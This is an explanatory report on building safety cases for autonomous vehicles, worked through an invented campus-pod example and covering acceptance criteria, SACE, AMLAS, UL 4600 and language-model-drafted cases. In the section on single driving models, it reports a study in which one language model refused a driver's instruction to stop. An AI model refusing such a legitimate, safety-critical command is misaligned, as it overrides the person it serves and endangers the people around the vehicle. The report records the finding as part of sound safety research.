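The broadest criterion is absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out Waymo's approach, notes that this definition depends on public agreement about how much risk is acceptable. The criterion can include considerations that a single rate would miss. American regulators, for example, may consider how useful a product is and whether a safer design was feasible. But data cannot refute such a claim until someone turns it into narrower ones. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous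 products, leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case.

Another criterion is that the machine must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is easy to understand and compares the machine with what it replaces. The comparison also excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the average worse. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this benchmark, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain in a report for the Department for Transport. But it is hard to specify what counts as a competent and careful driver.

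A fixed rate does not require an imaginary driver. The 2022 text of the EU regulation suggested one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. (SORA's limit on deaths per flight hour is a criterion of the same kind.) Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, emphasise that this was only an example, and that manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. A fixed rate is easy to compare with a count of deaths, but the EU's figure still depends on human driving because it comes from human accident records. Because the limit is set per hour, it also allows a vehicle travelling at 25 km/h four times as many deaths per kilometre as one travelling at 100 km/h.

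The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft regulation because it let manufacturers set the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. ETSC wanted the authorities to set them. A manufacturer may know its vehicle and its roads better than an authority does, but it also gains from a lenient limit.

The fourth criterion, which is the main one in the UK, is that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers have to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost more than its benefit reasonably justifies. Unlike a fixed limit, this criterion still applies after the pods have met their target, so if a cheap sensor would prevent half of the remaining collisions, the company has to fit it. But a collision rate alone can't show that the company has done everything practicable. The engineers can make the criterion more testable by writing a claim about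 each measure they rejected, for instance that slowing the pods to 15 km/h outside the library would prevent less than one injury in ten years.

Koopman and Widen think this criterion and absence of unreasonable risk are more similar in practice than they look. Regulators who use either one tend to ask whether the developer should have reduced a particular risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm.

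The pod company could combine several criteria by setting a fixed limit on the collision rate, justifying it by comparison with human-driven campus shuttles, and looking for practicable improvements to each remaining hazard. Collision data could refute the claim that the pods stay below the limit, but the company needs a separate argument that the limit is low enough.

### How the human benchmark changes the answer

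Koopman and Widen give recent figures of about one death per 74 million miles on American roads and one per 192 million on British roads. A robotaxi fleet with one death per 100 million miles would be safer than average American traffic but nearly twice as deadly as British traffic. Death rates vary even more by type of road. In Pennsylvania, the rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Pods that run only on quiet campus roads should not get credit for avoiding highway crashes.

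Comparing an automated fleet with human drivers can also mislead when the fleet's vehicles are newer. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because all its vehicles have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person driving one of the fleet's vehicles would be safer than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the emergency braking hides the harm done by the computer driver.

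The choice of benchmark matters more when the system is close to the threshold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. Either benchmark would give the same verdict. If a fleet were only 10 per cent better than average drivers, the choice of benchmark could decide whether it passed.

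Regulators can also use a simulated driver as the benchmark. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two models of a competent and careful driver, both of which respond only by braking. One simulated driver waits until a car cutting in from the next lane is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of that lane. It then takes a fixed 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger.

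Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the cars' movements from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 reconstructed events ended in a crash.

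The model with the fixed delay usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of 0.5 seconds. It crashed three times, always because the other car moved across quickly. The predictive model usually braked earlier than the driver, by a median of 0.7 seconds, and never crashed. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

A vehicle could match the slower model and still crash where ordinary drivers do not. The more cautious model could make the test too strict, because it may avoid crashes that even a careful driver could not. The sample was small and covered only one manoeuvre, and Olleja and colleagues left out drivers the original study recorded as distracted. But two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the group was closer to average or below-average drivers than to "competent and careful" ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should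 have reacted sooner than these drivers did.

These models were built for encounters with other vehicles, so the pod company could not use them for a pedestrian who steps off a kerb. Campus shuttles are a closer comparison, but they may have too few injuries to give a reliable rate. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the EU rule does not require manufacturers to use accident data from services that are not truly comparable. The company can then choose a fixed rate, as long as it explains the figure's source.

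### A frequency budget for each class of harm

The pods' claim counts a sprained wrist and a death as one injury collision each. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose a method that counts them separately, intended to replace the ISO 26262 ratings for automated driving. They argue that nobody can list every situation an automated vehicle might meet, and that exposure is not a fixed input, because a vehicle that slows near parked cars will get into fewer emergencies.

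Developers who use the method first define classes of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and give each class a maximum frequency. They then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A collision with a pedestrian below 10 km/h could be one type. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal for the engineers. Using injury data, the developers estimate how often each type leads to each class of harm. For every class, the contributions must add up to less than the budget:

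*frequency from type 1 + frequency from type 2 + … + frequency from type n < budget for the class*

Warg and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers in which 70 per cent of slow collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones. Preventing some of these collisions would reduce both kinds of injury, but the engineers would have a harder goal to meet.

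For the pods, one injury per million kilometres equals 100 per 100 million. The company might divide this budget as follows, again with invented figures.

| Injury collisions with pedestrians, per 100 million km | All injuries | Light | Serious or fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| From 10 to 25 km/h | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Budget | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The table assumes that a quarter of the faster collisions cause serious or fatal injuries. Suppose hospital records show that the true share is half. The total is still 80, so the original claim still holds, but the number of serious or fatal injuries rises from 8 to 13 and exceeds its budget. To get back below 10, the company would have to reduce the faster collisions from 20 to fewer than 14.

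The norm can also include incidents without injuries. In one of Warg and colleagues' incident types, a vehicle approaches a person at more than 10 km/h and comes within a metre. This hurts nobody but could frighten the person into a dangerous move.

Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to a document that states how many deaths and injuries a developer is allowed to cause. They reply that current standards also allow deaths and injuries, but less openly. Under ISO 26262, for example, thousands of software elements can inherit level A from a single safety goal, even though their risks add up.

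Careful definitions can ensure that every incident belongs to a type, but the estimated frequencies may still be wrong. Some incidents are also hard to define, such as a crash between two other cars after one of them swerves around the automated vehicle.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new configuration is ready for the road. Waymo does not try to add everything up as described above.

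| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Mainly measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Causes of hazards, their estimated risk and the measures against them | Judged, with targets and completion rates |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do | Judged |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its test, and the risk from any that do not | Measurable tests, judged residual risk |
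| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that others cause, against a model of an attentive driver | Measured |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, against a human benchmark | Measured |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slowing | Measured |
| 7. Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations, plus a review of selected events | Mostly measured |
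| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judged, using measured results |
| 9. High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injuries, and performance in them | Both |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug | Judged |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps in the requirements, rated for likelihood and severity | Judged, with deadlines for fixing them |
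| 12. Field safety | New problems in daily operation, and whether to suspend the service | Judged |

Only criteria 4 to 7 depend mainly on comparing a number with a benchmark or target. Even for these, Waymo has to choose the benchmark, and the experiment with the two UN models shows how much a simulated driver can affect the result. The paper does not give the targets, so an outsider can learn that Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with a human one, but not what margin it requires.

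Specialists at Waymo recommend the targets, a committee of senior staff reviews them, and a safety board approves them before each evaluation. Approving the targets beforehand makes it harder to choose ones that fit the results. Favarò and colleagues call the final decision a "qualitative aggregation" of all twelve criteria, none of which has formal priority over the others. The board can also limit the fleet's mileage or introduce the new version gradually.

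Favarò and colleagues consider a full numerical total of the risks unachievable at present. This is reasonable for risks like cyberattacks, since nobody knows how often a capable attacker will try. Any figure would be a guess, and adding it to a measured collision rate would make the total less reliable. Under Waymo's approach, however, no single set of data could refute the overall decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to determine readiness. The pod company could set numerical limits for what it can count, give written reasons for the rest, and publish both.

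### When the average hides an unacceptable risk

Koopman and Widen's main objection, which applies to any criterion based on total harm, is that the total can fall while the remaining harm is concentrated on one group. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, total deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. If 20 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 40 of every 50 would be afterwards.

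The same could happen on the campus. Suppose 1 per cent of the pods' conflicts are with wheelchair users, whom the sensors recognise late. In a million kilometres, the pods have 100 conflicts with wheelchair users and 9,900 with other pedestrians. If they injure a wheelchair user once in 1,000 conflicts and anyone else once in 20,000, the expected total is about 0.6 injuries. The claim is true even though a wheelchair user is 20 times as likely as anyone else to be injured in a conflict.

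*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) explains why this seems unfair even when the total falls. It uses Hansson's distinction between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. Passengers benefit from the pods, and the company decides how they drive. A wheelchair user on the path is exposed to the risk but may have no share in the benefit or the decision, and nobody has asked for her consent.

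A low average can also hide unlawful driving. Tesla recalled cars whose software rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen argue that such behaviour would be unacceptable even if a study found that it prevented rear-end collisions. They point out that courts judge the particular case, and that having saved a thousand lives does not excuse one homicide.

The strongest reason to rely on the total is that people also die when deployment is delayed. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND report that favours deploying automated vehicles once they are even 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and they accept that extra restrictions could reduce the overall benefit. Their point about the courts does not settle whether to rely on the total, because a law about blame does not determine whether fewer deaths would be better. The disagreement is about whether a lower risk for most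 people can justify a higher risk for a few who did not agree to it.

Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet together, with a limit on total risk as only one of them. The pod company could keep its original claim and add these:

- For wheelchair users, children and any other group named in advance, the pods cause no more than one injury per 10,000 conflicts.
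- The pods come to a complete stop at every stop line.
- A stationary pod clears the way for an ambulance within 30 seconds.

The ambulance constraint is based on real incidents. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed that these cases harmed anyone, so they would barely affect an injury rate.

*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) applies the idea of constraints to an autonomous ferry, writing each constraint as a guarantee that must hold whenever certain assumptions are true. The pods' guarantee about ambulances might assume that the siren is on and that the pod has room to move aside. If a pod blocks an ambulance, the company can check whether the pod broke its guarantee or an assumption was false. If sirens are often off at night, the assumption is poor and the company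 has to change the design.

Some of these constraints are much easier to refute than others. One video of a pod rolling over a stop line would disprove the claim that pods always stop. The limit for wheelchair users is far harder to check in normal service, because the pods would have to drive 100 million kilometres to have 10,000 conflicts with wheelchair users. The company would need track tests with a dummy in a wheelchair, and probably simulations as well. It should also name the groups before it looks at the results, because almost any record, divided finely enough, will contain a group that did badly by chance.

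## Building the argument from the claim down to the evidence

The pod company wants to claim fewer than one injury collision with a pedestrian per million kilometres. It can't test this directly before opening the service, because the pods would have to drive several million kilometres first. So the engineers keep dividing the claim until each claim at the lowest level could be refuted by a specific result. For example, "The detector works at dusk" is too broad, so they narrow it to "In the dusk recordings from the campus, the detector reported every pedestrian by the time the pod was 12 metres away", which a single late report in the log would refute.

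### Four ways to divide a claim

The most obvious way to divide the claim is by hazard, with one subclaim for each entry in the hazard table stating that the company has that hazard under control. This keeps the argument close to the ways people get hurt, but it covers only the hazards in the table. If nobody thought of a pod rolling backwards down the ramp by the library, the argument has no branch for it, and nothing shows that one is missing. Combinations are also easy to miss, since slightly late detection and slightly weak brakes may each be tolerable alone but not together.

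Dividing the claim by component gives separate claims about the detector, the planning software and the brakes. Suppliers already test their own parts, so evidence is easy to find, but this approach makes it easy to overlook problems between the parts. Suppose the detector's engineers count a pedestrian as found if the report comes within a second, while the brake engineers assumed half a second. Both parts pass their tests, but at 25 km/h the pod can travel 3.5 metres further than planned before it starts to brake.

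Dividing a claim by operating condition exposes weaknesses that an average would hide, such as a detector that does well overall but badly at dusk. But five levels of light, four kinds of weather and three densities of crowd make 60 combinations, and most of them will have few test results. If engineers merge some combinations to get more data for each, they may miss a problem specific to rain at dusk. They can also overlook problems that occur when conditions change, such as when a camera needs a moment to adjust after a vehicle leaves an underpass.

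The company could instead follow the product's life cycle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into setting requirements, testing, and operation after deployment, then splits these phases into 15 stages taken from engineering standards. Each stage has one claim for each of six factors borrowed from factory quality control, making 90 claims in total. The factors are people, tools, methods, materials (which here include datasets and test results), the organisation's environment, and measurement.

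A grid like this can reveal causes that the other divisions miss, such as untrained staff labelling the training images. Chen and colleagues chose the six factors because they regard them as exhaustive, but a heading for "people" does not guarantee that anyone will think of the labellers. Showing that a team worked carefully also does little to show that the pod will be safe on the path outside the library, because a team can follow every procedure and still build a pod that hits someone.

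Traditional safety cases often mix these approaches. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that fields like aviation and nuclear power usually divide the argument by components, processes and operating conditions. This works well when engineers understand each component and the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Developers of a learned model have no full specification of its behaviour and discover much of what it does by testing it. They may reach a component such as a detector and find that the design gives them no useful way to divide it further.

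### The argument steps of Assurance 2.0

Each division of a claim into subclaims is a step of reasoning that can be wrong even if all the subclaims are true. To make this reasoning easier to check, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter form of the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation that allows only five kinds of step.

| Step | What it does | In the pod example |
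|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe on the campus" becomes a limit on injury collisions |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with another that supports it | A claim about detection in real conflicts becomes one about detection in recordings |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | Detection is split into daylight, dusk and rain |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The injury rate follows from the conflict rate and the chance of injury in each conflict |
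| Evidence incorporation | Connects a result to a claim about that result | The test log supports a claim about what the detector reported |

Most steps also need a side-claim, which is a separate claim that justifies the step itself. If the engineers divide a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards and considered them in combination as well as singly. The intended logic is:

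*if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true*

Logicians call this kind of step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, because an inductive step, which falls short of a guarantee, contains an unstated doubt. They suggest that while a case is unfinished, engineers can add the side-claim "something missing here" and leave it unsupported as a reminder.

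Stating the doubt as a side-claim shows a reviewer which claim to challenge, but the doubt remains. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so the support for the side-claim will usually be that a competent team carefully applied an accepted method. The deductive form could make the case look more certain than it is, though Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises are only plausible and that some steps will have to stay inductive.

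*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a boy asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The argument for letting Tim drive has four parts: he meets the legal requirements, he has never had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. All four could be true of a dangerous driver. The argument lacks a side-claim that the four parts together are enough, and that side-claim would need support from statistics on young men's driving.

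Bloomfield and Rushby would put those statistics in a separate document, which they call a theory. Specialists write and review it, and the case refers to it. The argument about Tim then stays short enough to read, and other cases can use the same theory. The pod company could do the same with the physics of braking.

### What someone measured and what it shows

A test result often supports a slightly different claim from the one the engineers need. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend two claims at the bottom of each branch, one about "something measured" and another above it about "something useful".

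An example from the Second World War illustrates the gap. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from missions, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed more armour, rather than the fuselage as the counts seemed to suggest, because planes with heavy engine damage had not survived to be counted.

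The pod company could make the same mistake. Suppose each pod saves a recording only when its detector reports a person, and the engineers later test the detector on these recordings. If the detector misses someone, there is no recording of that person, so it could get a perfect score on the test and still miss people every day. The engineers need another way to find the pedestrians it missed, such as continuous recording or fixed cameras along the paths.

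Results from an older version of the system create a similar gap. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle, which decides whether a test's outcome was correct. Its developers validated it thoroughly against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed, that work provides no evidence about how the oracle judges tests of the new requirements. The engineers should ask whether they would have seen the same result if their claim were false.

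### SACE and the top of the pods' argument

The company can use existing argument patterns for the upper part of its case. These are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) provide a set of them in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which describes a method they developed at the University of York.

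The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The pattern divides this claim into two, one about safety inside the defined operating context and one about safety outside it. To support the first claim, engineers must show that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario. They do this through a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control those scenarios.

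The method has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios in it, and write the safe operating concept. They derive safety requirements from the concept, justify the design, and look for failures that the design could introduce. The remaining stages deal with operation outside the defined context and with verification. At each level of the design, engineers show with evidence that it meets a requirement, turn the requirement into more detailed ones for the level below, or do both.

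SACE marks points in the diagram where a reader needs extra grounds for confidence, for example that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. These grounds serve much the same purpose as a side-claim in Assurance 2.0. The guidance takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, which for the pods means the limit on injury collisions. It does not cover the additional risks of several autonomous systems working together. A pod waiting at a crossing could block the next pod's view of a child, so the company has to add interactions between its pods to the argument.

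With SACE's main division in place, the engineers might support their claim with four subclaims (all figures are invented):

- Inside the operational design domain, the pods have no more than 10,000 conflicts with pedestrians per million kilometres.
- The detector reports the pedestrian too late in no more than 3 of every 100,000 conflicts.
- After a timely report, the pod fails to stop short of the pedestrian in no more than 2 of every 100,000 conflicts.
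- When pods have left the domain, they cause no more than 0.1 injury collisions for every million kilometres the fleet drives.

If every late report and every failure to stop causes an injury, which is pessimistic because many people jump back, the calculation is:

*10,000 × (3 + 2) / 100,000 + 0.1 = 0.6 injury collisions per million kilometres*

The result is well below one, but the side-claim for this step is false. Under that side-claim, a conflict inside the domain can lead to an injury only through late detection or a failure to stop after a timely report. A pod at 25 km/h that takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 9.5 metres to stop. If someone steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the pod will hit them even if the detector reports at once and the brakes work perfectly.

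So the engineers need another subclaim, about speed. The pods must slow down wherever a person could suddenly step out, so that people enter a pod's path within its stopping distance in no more than 2 of every 100,000 conflicts. This raises the total to 0.8. The claim still holds, and the design now has a requirement that nobody had written down.

Adding the failure rates does not require the failures to be independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The multiplication, however, requires failure rates that reflect the mix of conflicts the pods meet in use. If the engineers measured the rates mostly at noon and most conflicts happen at dusk, the answer will be wrong. The limit for wheelchair users also needs its own branch.

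The branch on leaving the domain follows SACE's stage for operation outside the context. In heavy rain, a pod has to recognise that it has reached the boundary, slow down and stop where it does not block a crossing. The company needs evidence for each of these steps, and for what happens when a person takes control or the rain eases and the pod starts again.

### AMLAS and the detection branch

The detection branch runs from a broad claim to a test log in four steps.

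| Step | The claim becomes | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: what "in time" means | The detector has reported any pedestrian in view by the time the pod is 12 metres away | 12 metres is enough to stop from 25 km/h on the wettest surface in the domain |
| Decomposition by operating condition | Separate claims for dry daylight, dry dusk, and rain at any hour | These cover the whole domain, with limits that add up to no more than 3 in 100,000 |
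| Substitution, for dusk | The detector did this for every pedestrian in the dusk recordings | People in the recordings are as hard to detect as people in real conflicts, and there are enough of them |
| Evidence incorporation | The log of the test, with the version of the software and the recordings used | The labels are correct, and nobody removed difficult recordings |

The side-claim about the recordings is probably the hardest to support, because most people a pod passes are walking in plain view, while people in conflicts are more likely to be running or half hidden by a parked bicycle. The engineers could select recordings that resemble conflicts, or stage conflicts on a track with dummies, but they would then have to argue that their selection or staging was realistic.

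A learned detector also raises questions about how its developers made it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, another York method, which replaces SACE for components that use machine learning. AMLAS covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and has six stages, each with an argument pattern.

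The engineers first establish what the component contributes to safety. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector, which can miss a stop sign or confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one. It can also read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that a car on a motorway stops for a sign meant only for vehicles on the exit. A single accuracy score would count these errors equally, although their consequences differ.

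The second stage turns the system's safety requirements into requirements that developers can test on the model. For the pods, "report pedestrians in time" becomes the 12-metre rule and a requirement that the rule holds in rain and low sun.

Data come next, because a learned model gets much of its specification from its training examples. The AMLAS guidance requires developers to consider whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Street scenes filmed from the roof of a lorry would not be very relevant to a pod with cameras at waist height. A dataset without wheelchair users would be incomplete. It would be inaccurate if the people labelling the images had drawn the boxes round pedestrians incorrectly, and unbalanced if it had a thousand pale jackets for every dark coat.

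In the training stage, developers must justify their choice of model and how they trained it. Verification then tests whether the model meets its safety requirements on inputs that were not used in training. The developers should not see these test data in advance, or they might tune the model to them. The deployment stage checks whether the system still meets its safety requirements once the model is installed. A detector that passed every test on an office computer may run more slowly in a pod, and the planning software may handle the detector's occasional errors badly. A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to earlier work. If the detector fails in low sun, for example, they may need to make the requirement more precise, collect more evening images and train the model again.

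Bloomfield and Rushby argue that an assurance case should explain why a system is safe, with reasons that come from its design. They warn that finding such reasons afterwards may be infeasible for learned systems, which lack the structure that would provide them. AMLAS can give good grounds for trusting the data, the training and the test results, but they don't explain how the detector recognises a person.

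### What UL 4600 requires a case to cover

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, is most useful for guarding against omissions. It requires a safety case with claims, an argument and evidence, but leaves notation and design methods to the developer. The case must cover risk assessment, autonomy functions, and interaction with people inside and outside the vehicle. It must also cover software and systems engineering, dependability, data and networks, testing, tools and bought-in components. Further chapters cover the life cycle, maintenance, safety metrics and independent assessment.

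Under each heading, the standard lists points to consider, with examples and common pitfalls. For instance, the maintenance chapter might lead the pod company to ask who cleans the cameras and how anyone would notice a scratched lens. The subclaims above leave out cleaning, although detection depends on it.

UL 4600 complements the York methods, SACE and AMLAS. The York methods set the order of work and the structure of the argument, and UL 4600 helps to find what the argument has left out. But UL 4600's list reflects what its writers had seen or imagined, so a company that treats it as complete may miss hazards, just as it may if it relies on its own list.

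### When one model does the driving

The pods' argument has a detection branch because the pods have a detector, and engineers can compare its output with where people actually were. Some newer systems have no such part. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions, often with a commentary.

If the company used one, there would be no separate report of a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, so the claims about detection and stopping would merge into a single claim that the pod stops short of people. The engineers could still divide that claim by situation, but when a pod failed to stop, they could not easily tell whether it had missed the person or had detected them and driven on. The commentary would not show which had happened, since a model might describe a pedestrian correctly without using that information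 to drive.

Instructions bring new hazards as well. A passenger could tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes or waiting at an intersection. Because an ordinary hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, Yu and colleagues added "safe events" to theirs, which describe what should happen after a safe instruction.

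They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images in a simulator. They included safe instructions because a car that refuses them may not reach its destination and will collect penalty points in the simulator. A better reason on a real road is that a passenger who sees a child run out may shout "stop", and it would be dangerous for the car to refuse.

The side-claim is much harder to support here than in a division by hazard, because people can phrase an instruction in many different ways, and words that are safe on an empty road can be deadly at a crossing. Yu and colleagues worked with nine ordinary manoeuvres and left ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later work.

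Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested a different kind of system, in which a language model turns a driver's speech into commands for the vehicle. They gave 30 spoken commands to each of four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some models responded in under 0.1 seconds, but some of those that do best on other tasks took many seconds, and a pod travelling at 25 km/h covers about 7 metres per second. One model refused an instruction to stop. The experiment was meant to show that such failures can happen, and it does not establish how often they would occur on the road. Newer models may also be faster.

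Feakins and colleagues drew an argument for a single hazard, delayed steering, and left the unsupported parts visible. One of these parts concerns a safety monitor, since they could not say how it would work. They also point out that a carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model has no control over its data or training. The carmaker therefore could not carry out the data and training stages of AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues did not design for such models. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may also change the model after the assessment, so that the vehicle no longer runs the version described in the case.

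The usual proposal is to surround the model with simpler mechanisms. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for systems that learn the whole driving task is still mainly benchmark results, and predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that monitor or restrict the model while it drives.

An independent obstacle sensor that could brake the pod would again give the company two claims it can test separately, one about detecting people and one about stopping. But these claims would be about the sensor and its brakes, and the driving model could remain poorly understood. The argument would also need a new side-claim that the sensor does not fail in the same conditions as the model. For example, low sun could blind both if they rely on cameras.

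### Cases drafted by language models

Writing a full case by hand is slow. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sivakumar (2024) mentions an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to about 400 other documents. Sivakumar asked GPT-4 to write cases for three systems and compared the drafts with published cases. The drafts were moderately accurate and close to the originals in meaning.

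Odu, Belle and Wang ran a similar test on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. They first used three of the six AMLAS stages to write a case by hand for the component that predicts where other road users will go. After two of the researchers reviewed it, the case had 38 elements, including 15 claims and 5 references to evidence.

They then had GPT-4o write ten cases for the same component, five from a detailed prompt and five from a minimal one. The detailed prompt contained the AMLAS patterns, rules for filling them in, a worked example from another system, an explanation of the notation and information about Apollo. The minimal prompt contained little more than a request for a safety case. The researchers scored each draft by its similarity to their own case, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

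| Average similarity to the handwritten case | With patterns and information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similar meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The difference is large, but it does not show that the better-informed drafts were good arguments. The information about Apollo included material the researchers had produced while writing their own case, so GPT-4o was given part of the answer. Without the patterns, nothing directed GPT-4o to structure its case the same way, and a sound argument with a different structure would have scored badly too. The two conditions also differed in too many ways to tell which addition helped.

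The reference case also has weaknesses. No Apollo developer had reviewed it, and it left out the AMLAS stages on data, training and verification. It requires the component to predict the future position of obstacles with an average error of no more than 0.001 metres. No system can predict to the millimetre where a pedestrian will walk, but a draft that copied this requirement would have scored higher than one that corrected it.

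*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a NASA study by Graydon and Lehman, raises a related objection to tests of whether language models understand assurance cases. In four of the works it examines, researchers quizzed the models with questions such as how many elements a notation has. The answers are in manuals available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Recalling a notation's symbols is also a different skill from judging whether a subclaim is missing.

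GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and current models would probably write much better drafts. A similarity score would be a poor test of this because it cannot show that a draft is better than the case it is compared with. Odu and colleagues plan to have people assess the drafts directly.

They suggest that people carry out the hazard analysis and gather the information, and that a language model then write the draft. Bloomfield and Rushby describe more cautious automation, where software fills in templates whose reasoning specialists have already reviewed. Either approach could save the pod company weeks of work on the parts of the case that follow a pattern. The engineers would still have to check the side-claims against how the pods actually work. A language model given only the test log and the AMLAS patterns could not account for the fact that the pods save a recording only when the detector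 reports someone.

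## Recording evidence so that each claim can be traced and rechecked

The company should document that the pods save a recording only when the detector reports someone. Otherwise, a reviewer could follow the link from the detection claim to a perfect test result without learning why the result is misleading.

### What an evidence record holds

Suppose the engineers switch the pods to continuous recording and repeat the dusk test. Their record might look like this (all details are invented).

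| Entry | Pedestrian detection at dusk |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the dry dusk recordings from the campus, the detector reports every pedestrian in view by the time the pod is 12 metres away |
| System | Detector build 4.2, camera model A, the pod's own computer |
| Conditions | Dry, within 30 minutes of sunset, six campus paths, 15 to 25 km/h |
| Data | Dusk set 7, recorded continuously in October, with a fingerprint of the files |
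| Method | Replay the recordings and compare the first report of each person with the distance that two labellers measured |
| Pass criterion | No report later than 12 metres, fixed on 1 November |
| Result | All 2,000 pedestrians reported in time, the latest at 12.3 metres; full log attached |
| Left out | 41 people whose distance the labellers could not measure |
| Earlier failure | Build 4.1 on dusk set 6: 3 late reports among 1,800 pedestrians |
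| Author and date | The test engineer, 8 November |
| Goes stale if | The camera, its position, the detector, the computer or the required distance changes, or someone corrects the labels |

The build number and the data version let another engineer repeat the test, because "the latest software" would refer to a different build a month later. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone adds, removes or alters a recording, recalculating the code gives a result that no longer matches the recorded one.

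The engineers fixed the pass criterion a week before the test, so they could not relax it to fit the result. They kept the failure of build 4.1 on file. They then retrained the detector and made new test recordings, because build 4.2 might have passed on the old ones by learning from them.

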